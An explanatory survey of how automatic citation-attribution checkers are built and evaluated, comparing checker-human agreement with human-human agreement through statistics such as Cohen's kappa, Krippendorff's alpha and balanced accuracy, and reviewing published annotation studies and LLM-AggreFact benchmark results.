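# Agreement between automatic attribution checkers and people, compared with agreement among people

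## What does an attribution checker decide, and how is agreement measured?

An attribution checker is a program that decides whether a passage cited for a statement supports it. The need for these programs grew as language models began attaching citations to their answers, in web search and in tools that summarise scientific literature. Readers assume that a cited source supports the sentence, but often it does not. Finding unsupported statements by hand is slow. *MiniCheck* (Tang et al., 2024) gives the example of machine-written biographies of 110 to 150 words. Each contains 26 to 41 facts, so comparing every fact with five documents takes 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

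Whether a checker can replace people in this work depends on how well its verdicts match theirs, and even careful people sometimes disagree. Researchers therefore tend to report two figures. *Human-human agreement* is how often two people who label the same items independently give the same verdict. *Checker-human agreement* is the same measure with a checker in place of one of the people. When the two are close, authors often take the checker to be reliable. For example, in *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures in search-augmented language models, three annotators labelled 200 sampled items for each of five classification tasks. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at least 0.811. Agreement between the checker and the annotators' majority vote, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.788 to 0.879. Interpreting these figures requires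 knowing what the raters had to decide and how each statistic works.

### Citation support

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) defines Attributable to Identified Sources, a standard that much later work builds on. A statement meets the standard if an ordinary listener would affirm it with "according to the passage" added at the front.

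The listener has to read the statement in its context. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the chatbot replies "he was 25 years old". Nobody can check that sentence alone, since "he" could be anyone. The rater first expands it to "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released" and then applies the test to the expanded sentence. Rashkin and colleagues therefore asked annotators whether they understood the output before showing them the source. They hid the source at first because people who can see it tend to be forgiving of a vague sentence.

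The definition leaves some room for judgment. A passage with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports the claim about his age only if the reader does the subtraction. A passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes supports "the trilogy runs for 558 minutes" only if the reader adds them up and knows that these three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues accept that raters will differ in background knowledge and in how strictly they apply the test, so even careful raters will sometimes disagree.

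Whether a passage supports a statement is separate from whether the statement is true. An encyclopedia printed in 1990 that lists Pluto as the ninth planet supports the statement "Pluto is the ninth planet", although astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006. A passage about Sydney's harbour does not support "Canberra is the capital of Australia", although that statement is true. *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022), a comparison of automatic checking methods, makes the same distinction. It argues that judging a statement against the given text alone is a better-defined task, because a verdict on real-world truth depends on what the judge knows and believes.

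Attribution scales differ in how they treat partly supported statements. Rashkin and colleagues used two levels, and a statement with a single unsupported detail was labeled "No, not fully attributable". *A Comparative Analysis of Faithfulness Metrics and Humans in Citation Evaluation* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) gives such statements their own label on a three-level scale: full support, where the citation backs every detail; partial support, where it backs some details while others are missing or contradicted; and no support. Its example of partial support is the statement that Australia's most humid place is Macquarie Island, which lies in the Southern Ocean off Tasmania. The citation supports the claim about humidity but doesn't mention the island's location.

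Honovich and colleagues argue for two levels because datasets label errors in many different ways, and a yes/no label lets researchers compare them. A system that filters out bad text also has to make a yes/no decision. With only two levels, somebody must decide how to count partial support. Of the 12,681 human-labelled pairs that Zhang and colleagues used, 6,616 had full support, 1,445 had partial support and 4,620 had none. The share of supported pairs is 52% if partial support counts as a failure and 64% if it counts as a success.

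### Three kinds of checker

Entailment models come from an older task, natural language inference, in which a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. When such a model is used as a checker, the passage is the premise and the statement is the hypothesis. Honovich and colleagues trained T5-11B, a language model with 11 billion parameters, on a set of difficult inference examples and used its probability of entailment as the score. AutoAIS, a checker common in citation research, is also a T5-11B model trained on inference data. It outputs "1" or "0", and Zhang and colleagues used the probability of "1" as its score. Honovich and colleagues found that performance fell steadily once the passage was longer than about 200 words. Zhang and colleagues had to cut web pages into chunks of at most 150 words because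 most of the methods they tested accept no more than 512. They also found that the best methods separated full support from no support fairly well but struggled with partial support, which is not very surprising because the models were not trained to judge how much of a statement a passage covers.

Other developers train small models specifically for this task. The best version of MiniCheck has 770 million parameters; it takes a document and a sentence and returns a number, normally between 0 and 1. Human-labelled errors are scarce, so Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate training examples. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together, and then a document containing both. Leaving out one of the two sentences gave a similar document that probably no longer supported the claim, and GPT-4 checked that it did not. MiniCheck therefore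 learned part of its standard of support from another model. Trained on about 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 from existing inference data, it scored within a point of GPT-4 on their benchmark at roughly one four-hundredth of the cost. *HalluGuard* (2025) also presents a small model for this task, a reasoning model evaluated on a later edition of the same benchmark.

The remaining kind is a general language model that is given a prompt and no training for the task. The user defines the labels, supplies the statement and the passage, and often tells the model to ignore outside knowledge. The model returns a label, sometimes with a reason or a quotation. *Verified Misguidance* used gpt-4o-mini this way. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims that language models back with verbatim quotes, used deepseek-v4-flash to sort claims into three levels of support. Moving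 from two levels to three only requires rewording the prompt. The drawback is that two teams using the same model with different prompts may well have different checkers.

### From score to verdict

To turn a checker's score into a verdict, someone has to choose the threshold above which the score counts as "supported". With a threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.62 becomes "supported" and 0.41 becomes "unsupported". With a threshold of 0.7, both become "unsupported". A higher threshold catches more bad citations but also rejects more good ones. A prompted model that returns only a label has no visible threshold, but an instruction such as "every detail must appear in the passage" controls its strictness in much the same way.

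Researchers disagree about how to set the threshold. Tang and colleagues put it at the midpoint of the score range for every dataset because they wanted a checker that works on new material without tuning. They add that most checkers return scores near the extremes, so small adjustments to the threshold matter little. *FactCG* (2025), which introduces another small trained checker, instead picks the best threshold for each dataset to two decimal places. It reports that a single shared threshold gave different results and might understate what the model can do.

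In *Schroedinger's Threshold*, Opitz (2024) found that the choice of measure can change which checker looks best. The study compared eleven scoring methods on nine datasets, first by the area under the curve, which is the probability that a supported item gets a higher score than an unsupported one and requires no threshold. Opitz then measured each method's accuracy on each dataset, using a threshold set on the other eight. The entailment model of Honovich and colleagues had the best average area under the curve, at 81.5, against 80.7 for Q2, a method that generates questions from the statement and answers them from the passage. Q2 had the higher accuracy, 75.0 to 74.0. These gaps are small, but the average over all eleven methods was 73.9 for area under the curve and only 64.0 for accuracy. Someone who has to flag citations in unlabelled documents should expect results closer to the accuracy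 figure.

One can also set the threshold to catch a chosen share of unsupported citations. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, take citations that people have labelled unsupported and place the threshold so that the chosen share of them scores at or below it. With 99 such citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th-lowest score. The checker will then flag a new unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%, if that citation resembles the ones used to set the threshold. The guarantee does not limit how many supported citations the checker also flags.

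### The statistics

*Raw agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to interpret but can be misleadingly high. If nearly all citations are good, two raters who approve everything without reading will always agree and will usually be right.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

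Pₒ is the raw agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected if the raters assigned labels at random but kept their own label frequencies. It is calculated by multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 when Pₒ equals Pₑ, and negative when Pₒ is lower than Pₑ.

On a three-level scale, plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, while weighted kappa penalizes confusing full support with no support more than confusing adjacent levels. *Verifiable by Construction* reports both for 70 claim-quote pairs. One annotator and the checker gave the same label to 91.4% of the pairs, as did the two annotators. Plain kappa was also similar, at 0.858 for the annotator and the checker and 0.853 for the two annotators. Weighted kappa was 0.911 and 0.858 respectively, largely because one annotator labelled a pair fully supported that the other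 labelled not supported at all.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected between pairs of labels drawn at random from all the raters' pooled labels. It is interpreted like kappa, and for two raters the two values are usually close. Its advantage is that it can handle any number of raters and missing labels. It suited Rashkin and colleagues, who had five annotators judge each example and reported moderate to high agreement.

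Kappa and alpha treat the raters as equals, whereas *balanced accuracy* compares the checker's verdicts with a gold label, the verdict that a benchmark treats as correct, which may come from one person, a vote or a discussion. It is the mean of the share of supported items that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported items that it rejects. A checker that accepts everything gets 0.5, whatever the mix of items. Two checkers can have similar balanced accuracy even if one errs mostly by accepting unsupported claims and the other by rejecting supported ones. On 208 human-labelled pairs from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims, Goo and colleagues found that AttrScore-3B, a small model trained for attribution, accepted 90% of the supported claims and rejected 54% of the unsupported ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. GPT-4o accepted 46% and rejected 92%, for a balanced accuracy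 of 0.69.

*Class-specific agreement* measures how far two raters agree on a single verdict. For "unsupported", it is twice the number of items that both raters call unsupported, divided by the total number of times the two raters use that label. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, credit Cicchetti and Feinstein with proposing separate figures for positive and negative decisions in 1990, to address kappa's odd behaviour when one class is much larger than the other.

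### One table, several answers

An invented example makes that behaviour visible. Two raters judge 100 citations, and each calls 90 of them supported.

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: supported | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Rater A: unsupported | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 84 + 4 = 88 citations, so raw agreement is 88%. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33. Agreement is 168/180, or 0.93, on "supported" and 8/20, or 0.40, on "unsupported".

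If the raters still disagree on 12 citations but each now calls 50 supported, they agree that 44 are supported and 44 are not.

| Measure | 90 supported, 10 unsupported | 50 supported, 50 unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.34 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy, with rater B as gold | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on "supported" | 0.93 | 0.88 |
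| Agreement on "unsupported" | 0.40 | 0.88 |

The figures in the middle column differ because each compares the same 12 disagreements with a different number. Raw agreement uses all 100 citations, agreement on "supported" uses the 84 that both raters approved, and agreement on "unsupported" uses only the 4 that both rejected. Kappa is low because two raters who each approved 90% of citations at random would be expected to agree on 82 out of 100. These raters agreed on 88, which is 6 of the 18 possible agreements beyond chance.

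For catching bad citations, the relevant figure is 0.40. Suppose rater B is a careful person and rater A is the checker that might replace them. Of the 10 citations the person would have flagged, the checker flags 4 and misses 6. It also flags 6 that the person would not have. A checker can therefore agree with a person on 88% of citations and still miss most of the bad ones.

Shankar and Bangdiwala show the same effect in two published tables, both with 85% raw agreement. Kappa is 0.70 in the table where the classes are about equal in size, but 0.32 in the one where both raters put 85 to 90% of the items in one class. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* plots kappa against the size of the larger class, and the drop becomes evident once that class holds more than 60% of the items, a share that citation data can easily exceed.

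Some statisticians regard the low kappa as a defect and have proposed replacements that stay closer to raw agreement. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend one of them, the B-statistic, but it seems a poor choice for this purpose because it can be high even when raters never agree on a "no". In another of their tables, the raters agree on 90 positive items and no negative ones, and disagree on the remaining 10. Kappa is −0.05 and the B-statistic is 0.895. Goo and colleagues instead compared checkers by their agreement on what to flag, because the large share of supported citations lowers kappa.

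Class-specific agreement can be unstable because it may rest on very few items. In the invented table, the 0.40 depends on the 16 citations that at least one rater called unsupported. If the raters had agreed to reject two more of the disputed citations, raw agreement would have risen from 88% to 90% and agreement on "unsupported" from 0.40 to 0.55. The usual remedy is to add extra bad citations to the sample. *Verifiable by Construction* took a similar approach, choosing 30 pairs that the checker had called fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. This tests agreement on the rare verdicts more fairly, but raw agreement and kappa then reflect the sample's mix of easy and hard verdicts, and may differ considerably on the documents where the checker will be used.

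## How often do people agree with each other about citation support?

Two people who independently judge whether a citation supports a claim usually give the same yes-or-no verdict on 80 to 95% of items. Published agreement figures that correct for chance range from 0.11 to 0.81. A good part of that variation comes from the choice of raters, scales and samples.

### The studies and their figures

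In the most elaborate of these studies, Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time annotators, none of whom had a background in linguistics. Five annotators judged each output, deciding whether the source supported everything in it. The outputs were answers from two collections of conversations (QReCC and Wizard of Wikipedia), summaries of news articles, and sentences describing tables. Depending on the task, two annotators gave the same answer 88 to 92% of the time, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.69 to 0.79.

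Crowd workers agreed somewhat less often. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, audited four search engines that write answers with citations. They recruited 34 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and all had passed a qualification round. Three raters labelled each of 250 randomly chosen answers. Pairs of raters agreed on 82.0% of verdicts about whether a single citation supported a statement, and on 82.2% of verdicts about whether all of a statement's citations together supported it. Liu and colleagues report no chance-corrected figure. On average, though, 74.5% of the engines' citations supported their statements. If raters chose "full support" about that often, they would agree on roughly 60% of citations by chance, and kappa would be around 0.55.

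For *ExpertQA*, Malaviya, Lee and colleagues (2023) recruited 484 experts, each with formal education and at least three years' work in one of 32 fields, to judge machine-written answers to their own questions. Only one expert judged each answer, so the study doesn't measure agreement between independent raters. As a check, the researchers took 60 questions each from engineering and medicine, fields they knew themselves, and recorded whether they agreed with the expert's labels. For most labels, they agreed more than 85% of the time. But they were reviewing existing labels, and it is easier to agree with a label than to reach the same one independently.

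Several smaller studies had people label the same items independently:

- In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024), three of the researchers sorted 398 items from one benchmark and 300 from another into four categories.
- Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, compared 160 claims from Wikipedia biographies with the sources cited for them. Two of three researchers rated each claim on a continuous scale from −1 (refuted) to 1 (fully supported).
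- For *DEER* (2025), a benchmark of machine-written expert reports, two people with a master's degree or equivalent experience judged 100 claims.
- *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), which compares two ways of answering questions from a small research library, had two outsiders label 100 cited claims.
- *SimInter* (2026) is further from citation work. Three graduate students checked 105 claims about a film viewer's tastes against the transcript of a simulated interview. The judgment is much the same, though, and the paper reports agreement in unusual detail.

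| Study | Raters | What they judged | Items | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues, QReCC | 5 per item, trained staff | Whole answer, yes/no | 200 per system | 89% | α 0.76 |
| Same, Wizard of Wikipedia | Same | Whole answer, yes/no | 200 per system | 88% | α 0.79 |
| Same, news summaries | Same | Whole summary, yes/no | 200 per system | 89% | α 0.69 |
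| Same, table descriptions | Same | One sentence, yes/no | 200 per system | 92% | α 0.74 |
| Liu and colleagues, single citation | 3 per item, screened crowd workers | Sentence and one source, three levels | Citations in 250 answers | 82.0% | Not reported |
| Same, all citations together | Same | Sentence and its sources, yes/no | Statements in 250 answers | 82.2% | Not reported |
| Malaviya and colleagues | 1 expert, then a check by the researchers | Sentence, complete/partial/missing | 120 questions | Over 85% for most labels | Not reported |
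| *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* | 3 researchers | Answer and citation, four categories | 398 and 300 | Not reported | Fleiss' κ 0.78 and 0.75 |
| Walden and colleagues | 2 of 3 researchers | Part of a sentence, −1 to 1 | 160 | Not reported | α 0.54 |
| *DEER* | 2 graduates | Claim, yes/no | 100 | Not reported | κ 0.80 |
| *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* | 2 outsiders | Claim, four levels | 100 | 91% | κ 0.74 |
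| Same, reduced to two levels | Same | Claim, yes/no | 100 | 94% | κ 0.81 |
| *SimInter* | 3 graduate students, no training round | Claim, four levels | 105 | 46–70% | κ 0.19–0.43 |
| Same, reduced to two levels | Same | Claim, yes/no | 105 | 89–93% | κ 0.11–0.37 |

(Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for three or more raters.)

Few of these rows can be ranked against one another. The ExpertQA figure can't be compared with the others because no one gave those answers a second label without seeing the first. Walden and colleagues' alpha is the only one in the table measured on a continuous scale, where ratings of 0.7 and 0.9 count as a small disagreement but would both be "yes" on a yes/no scale. The kappas and alphas all depend on the share of supported items, which differs between studies.

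*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), a study of legal citations, deliberately corrupted some citations and asked three analysts whether each citation was on point. The analysts agreed strongly even on the corruptions meant to be hard, which the paper takes as a sign that the corrupted citations were clearly wrong. That is reassuring about the test material, but it is weak evidence of how often people agree on ordinary citations, where errors may be less obvious. Also, only ten citations per dataset were rated by all three analysts, so one changed verdict moves a pair's raw agreement by ten percentage points.

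Comparisons inside one study are safer because the raters and items stay the same.

### What raises and lowers agreement

Merging levels can change raw agreement a lot, depending on whether partial support counts as a success or a failure. In *SimInter*, the most lenient student called 72 of the 105 claims supported, and the strictest called 26 supported. These two agreed on 46% of claims on the four-level scale. *SimInter* then counts "partially supported" as a success, which raises their agreement to about 90%. If partial support had counted as a failure, as it does for Rashkin and colleagues, they could have agreed on 56% at most, because they would have disagreed on at least 46 claims.

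The merger did not raise kappa much either. For the other two pairs of students, raw agreement rose by 33 and 19 points, but kappa fell from 0.30 to 0.20 and from 0.43 to 0.11 because almost every claim was now a "yes". The students agreed about which claims had some support but agreed little about which had none. Their class-specific agreement on "no", calculated from the published percentages, was between 0.14 and 0.42.

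A well-defined boundary between levels of support seems to matter more than the number of levels. *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* counts partial support as a failure, which is the harder choice, yet its two annotators agreed on 94 of 100 claims. They had written definitions and were told to be strict about the line between full and partial support. The *SimInter* students had no practice round and no rule about how much evidence the higher label required. The studies also differ in other ways, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

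Raters can disagree over both large and small units of text. A rater who judges a whole summary must reject it for one bad detail, which a second rater may overlook. Rashkin and colleagues still preferred to rate whole outputs, because two sentences that are each faithful can mislead when put together, for instance by reversing the order of events. A single sentence can also hold several claims, and Liu and colleagues point out that a citation marker after two statements may cover both or only the second. Splitting sentences into single facts removes that problem but doesn't guarantee agreement, and Walden and colleagues got an alpha of 0.54 when they did this. Their raters also chose different evidence. When each picked up to three sentences most relevant to a claim, the overlap between their choices had an average F1 score of only 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1.

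Long sources take longer to check, and Rashkin and colleagues suspect they also lower agreement. By the end of the project, their annotators spent 73 seconds on a conversational answer and 264 on a news summary, and alpha for support was lowest on the summaries. The low alpha is weak evidence, though, because raw agreement was 89% on both the summaries and QReCC, and the mix of labels differed. Three of the four sets of summaries had support rates of 87 to 99%, while rates in QReCC ranged from 22 to 88%.

 

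Agreement differed more clearly on the preliminary question of whether the output made sense by itself. Raw agreement was 96% on QReCC and 80% on the summaries, which came from clipped, often vague news highlights.

The effect of training is hard to isolate, because none of these citation studies compares trained and untrained raters on the same material. Rashkin and colleagues' procedure gives an idea of the effort involved. Their annotators first rated 50 to 100 items and wrote a reason for every verdict. The researchers checked the reasons for recurring mistakes and rewrote the instructions. Later they ruled on difficult cases the annotators had collected, and added the common ones to the guidelines. A project lead who audited the summary ratings approved 67% of the first sample and 100% of the fourth. However, the first sample was only 6% of 88 judgments, so the improvement may be smaller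 than it looks.

People trained together can also come to share a bias. Two of the researchers labelled 50 QReCC answers and 50 summaries themselves, first separately and then in discussion. The annotators agreed with these experts on support less often than with each other (78% against 89% on QReCC, and 86% against 89% on the summaries). They agreed with the experts only 60% of the time on whether a summary made sense by itself, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance. Where the two groups differed, the annotators tended to be more lenient than the experts, and shared leniency raises agreement among annotators.

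Even a subject expert's label can be unreliable when the claims are complex and time is short. In *DeepFact* (2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from machine-written research reports in areas where they had published. The researchers had planted claims with known answers, and told the specialists that full pay depended on passing hidden tests. The specialists got 60.8% of the planted claims right. This figure does not apply to citation support, because the specialists had to establish whether each claim was true, which can require searching for evidence as well as reading it closely.

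### Why people disagree

Raters disagree most often about partial support. In *MedCite* (2025), a study of citations in medical answers, a citation "may qualify" as partial support if the source discusses a class of treatments and the statement names one treatment in that class. For example, if the source is about statins and the statement is about atorvastatin, which is a statin, one rater could object that the source never names the drug, while another could reason that a fact about all statins must hold for this one. The word "may" allows either judgment. In *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, raters agreed most on the category "supportive" and less on "partially supportive" and "contradictory". In *SimInter*, one student chose "supported" and the other chose "partially supported" in 32% of all pairwise comparisons.

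Inference causes a second kind of dispute. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes an article about the city of Eugene, which was awarded the 2021 athletics world championships without a bidding process. The article says Osaka had also received the 2007 championships without one. A summary adds that Eugene's selection was not the first of this kind, which the article never states explicitly but which follows from it. Other inferences are only likely. Suppose a passage reports a strike in February and the closure of the factory in March, and the statement is that the strike closed the factory. Most readers would suspect that it did, and some raters will accept the statement, although the passage gives only the order of events.

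Raters also use their own knowledge when they judge support. In another of Ding and colleagues' examples, a golf article mentions that Jack Nicklaus collected his sixth green jacket in 1986, and a summary credits him with six wins at the Masters Tournament. A golf fan sees full support, but only because they know that the Masters winner receives a green jacket, which other readers may not know. Malaviya and colleagues give a similar example from chemistry. The statement recommends calcium carbonate for raising the pH of water, and the passage recommends alkalis without mentioning calcium carbonate. The expert marked the support as complete, presumably because a chemist knows that calcium carbonate is an alkali.

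Ding and colleagues blame such cases on Rashkin and colleagues' definition because it relies on an ordinary listener. Real raters differ in what they know, and guidelines seldom say how much of that knowledge they may use. Ding and colleagues therefore give a separate label to sentences that follow from the document only with outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences in their machine-written summaries got this label, which is enough to change an agreement figure. However, Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to make no assumptions beyond the text.

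Missing context causes a milder version of the same problem. An answer about a charity founded by John Mayer cited a passage whose key sentence calls the founder only "mayer". Rashkin and colleagues' annotators accepted the citation, but the experts did not, because the sentence might refer to a different Mayer. The statement itself can also lack context, as in the reply about George Harrison's age, and a rater who skips the question then has to guess what is missing.

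Some statements have two meanings. One summary in Ding and colleagues' collection says that a chemical plant was relocated "due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source dates the protests to 2007 but gives no date for the relocation. It therefore supports the statement if "in 2007" refers to the protests, but not if it refers to the relocation.

Some disagreement also comes from careless reading. In a preview of a title fight between José Aldo and Conor McGregor, Aldo is making the eighth defence of his belt, but in a summary the fight is McGregor's eighth defence. The right words are all in the source, so a rater who matches words without checking who holds the belt will approve the sentence. Anyone who looked again would see the mistake.

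This last test separates slips from the other causes. A rater who has made a slip will withdraw the verdict once someone points to the line, but the golf fan and the non-fan will not, because each has read the text correctly and applied a different standard. More care would not bring their verdicts together, but a rule on whether raters may use common knowledge about sport might. The rule would be a convention, and a different team could reasonably choose the opposite one. Even a rule would help little with the sentence about the chemical plant, so either somebody rewrites it or the dataset has to accept both answers. For this reason, Rashkin and colleagues let their experts label some examples "either option acceptable".

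The direction of the disagreements hints at whether they come from slips or from different standards. Equally careful raters should slip in both directions about equally often, while a difference in standards pushes disagreements one way. The most lenient and the strictest student in *SimInter* disagreed on 57 claims, and on at least 46 of these the lenient student chose "supported" and the strict one chose something lower. After looking at the verdicts, the researchers concluded that the strict student wanted near-verbatim evidence, while the other two accepted a paraphrase. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, the totals imply that five of the six yes/no disagreements ran in the same direction, although six is too few to conclude much. Rashkin and colleagues likewise traced most disagreements between annotators and experts to vague evidence or vague output. The evidence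 therefore points to interpretation as the larger cause, at least among raters with some preparation, though no study here counts slips directly.

### How reporting practice flatters agreement

Agreement can be much higher when it is measured after raters have talked than before, as two studies of other labelling tasks show. In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations* (2026), three PhD students rated 43 suggestions for improving websites. Fleiss' kappa was 0.38 when they worked alone and 0.72 after they debated the suggestions, although the debate changed only nine labels. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of why language models fail, two annotators agreed on 71.4% of 21 cases from one dataset before a calibration discussion. Afterwards, they agreed on 88.2% of cases across the study, and the main results use only these later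 labels. Some of that increase could be luck, because the first figure comes from only 21 cases.

Discussion is a sensible way to produce good labels, but agreement after discussion shows that these particular raters can settle their differences. To estimate how often two people who haven't conferred would agree, readers need the figure from before discussion, which both papers report. If a paper reports agreement only after training on the same items, readers can't recover that earlier figure.

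Ding and colleagues revised labels more extensively. A second annotator reviewed each existing label, and five language models then checked most of them. The annotators rechecked any label that a model disagreed with. This probably caught many mistakes, but the revised labels don't show how often two people would have agreed on their own.

Dropping disputed items has a stronger effect. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* kept only annotations on which all three raters agreed, so agreement on the remaining items is perfect by construction. The *SimInter* figures show what such a filter can remove. At two levels, all three students agreed on 90 of the 105 claims. The published percentages imply that 15 or 16 claims were rejected by at least one student and at most one by all three. Keeping only the unanimous claims would leave 90, at most one of them unsupported. Testing a checker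 on that set would show almost nothing about whether it can catch unsupported claims.

Less visible filters have the same effect. Rashkin and colleagues asked about support only when the annotator had first found the output understandable, and they excluded items that annotators had flagged as too garbled or too technical to judge. Both steps are reasonable, but they meant that annotators judged support only for outputs they felt they understood. Unclear claims also matter when people are compared with a checker. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), agreement between researchers and a language model rose by six points once the team left out one system whose claims were hard to interpret.

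The choice of statistic can also make agreement look higher. On whether a statement's citations together supported it, Liu and colleagues report pairwise agreement of 82.2% and an F1 score of 91.1 for individual raters against the majority verdict. The two figures contain the same information. Each rater's own vote helps to form the majority, and with three raters and two labels, the match with the majority always lies halfway between pairwise agreement and 100%. By the same arithmetic, about 73% of verdicts were unanimous, so one of the three raters dissented on more than a quarter of the statements.

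Most published datasets don't record such disagreement. Outside their sample of 250, Liu and colleagues had each answer labelled once. *DEER* resolves its two evaluators' differences into a single ground truth and then scores models against it. A kappa of 0.80 on 100 yes/no claims means the two evaluators differed on up to ten of them, and a checker that gives the same label as the overruled evaluator on one of those claims counts as wrong.

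## How well do checkers reproduce the human labels in benchmarks, and how sound are those labels?

The leading attribution checkers of November 2026 reach a balanced accuracy of about 79.5% on LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that many developers use. A checker that accepted every claim would get 50%. The remaining 20 points or so are due partly to mistakes by the checkers and partly to mistakes in the labels.

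### How a benchmark produces a score

A benchmark stores a passage, a statement and a gold label for each item. Its developers usually start from other people's annotations, settle on one verdict where several people judged the same item, and reduce longer scales to two levels. In LLM-AggreFact, which Tang and colleagues released with MiniCheck, a statement counts as unsupported whether the passage contradicts it or never mentions it. To score a checker, a tester runs it on every passage and statement without the label, then counts how often its verdict matches the label.

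Many studies report an F1 score as well as balanced accuracy. The F1 for one label equals class-specific agreement, with the gold label as the second rater. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for all the labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

These scores are meaningful only if the annotator and the checker judged the same material, and sometimes they didn't. *AttributionBench* (2024) pooled seven existing datasets, including ExpertQA and the search-engine audit by Liu and colleagues, and balanced them so that half of the items were supported. Even a version of GPT-3.5 trained on the task reached a macro F1 of only about 80%. In a manual review of more than 300 errors, about two-thirds came from overlooking a fine detail, but about a quarter arose because the annotators had seen different information from the model. For example, an annotator might open a whole web page and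 find the supporting sentence near the bottom, while the dataset stores only an excerpt from the top. The annotator would label the item "supported", and a checker that judged the excerpt correctly would answer "unsupported". The benchmark would count this as an error by the checker, even though both answers were correct for the text each was given.

*Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* avoids this problem by building its items from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, so each label follows from how the item was built. If an answer depends on two facts and the citation contains only one, the label is partial support. The study compared 25 automatic evaluators with one another and with human evaluators, and found that the automatic ones did poorly on fine distinctions such as partial support. Labels made from a graph are consistent, but they reflect a rule about which facts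 are present. People reading ordinary prose may apply a looser rule, so the labels still need a human check.

Both studies tested models that are now old, so their scores are outdated. The mismatch between what annotators and checkers see can still affect any benchmark.

### Standings on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact now combines eleven datasets with 29,320 test claims, 78% of them supported. The ClaimVerify labels come from the crowd workers in Liu and colleagues' audit, although *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, the page that introduced LLM-AggreFact's public ranking, describes all the labels as the work of expert annotators. Most answers in that audit, like those in ExpertQA, had only one rater.

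The table gives the composition of the test set and the balanced accuracy of recent systems, as reported by Hobbs and Hinson (2026) in *GauntletScore*. They took the published scores from the leaderboard on 9 November 2026 and rechecked them on 15 November.

| Dataset | Claims come from | Supported | Unsupported | Six leading published systems | GauntletScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | Multi-sentence news summaries | 501 | 57 | 63.9–67.8 | 76.5 |
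| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 285 | 273 | 75.5–78.6 | 75.0 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 554 | 172 | 72.4–75.3 | 74.7 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of meetings | 622 | 150 | 79.7–83.7 | 80.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia articles | 111 | 247 | 82.7–87.1 | 81.9 |
| REVEAL | Steps in chains of reasoning | 400 | 1,310 | 88.6–91.6 | 90.6 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from search engines | 789 | 299 | 71.4–78.6 | 77.5 |
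| FactCheck-GPT | Chatbot answers | 376 | 1,190 | 77.0–80.8 | 80.9 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 2,971 | 731 | 59.0–60.6 | 60.0 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,121 | 790 | 82.7–89.2 | 89.3 |
| RAGTruth | Text written from supplied documents | 15,102 | 1,269 | 87.0–90.5 | 87.8 |

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a larger successor to MiniCheck, led an early edition of the leaderboard, from the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1. The five best published systems are now all *decision models*, which answer a closed question with a probability instead of writing text. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), TypeSafe introduced the category with a model called Jev, and others soon released open models with the same interface. The highest published average is 79.5, for Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max, followed by Cloudflare's Clef at 79.0, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider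 at 78.7 each, and Liquid AI's d1-ultra at 78.5.

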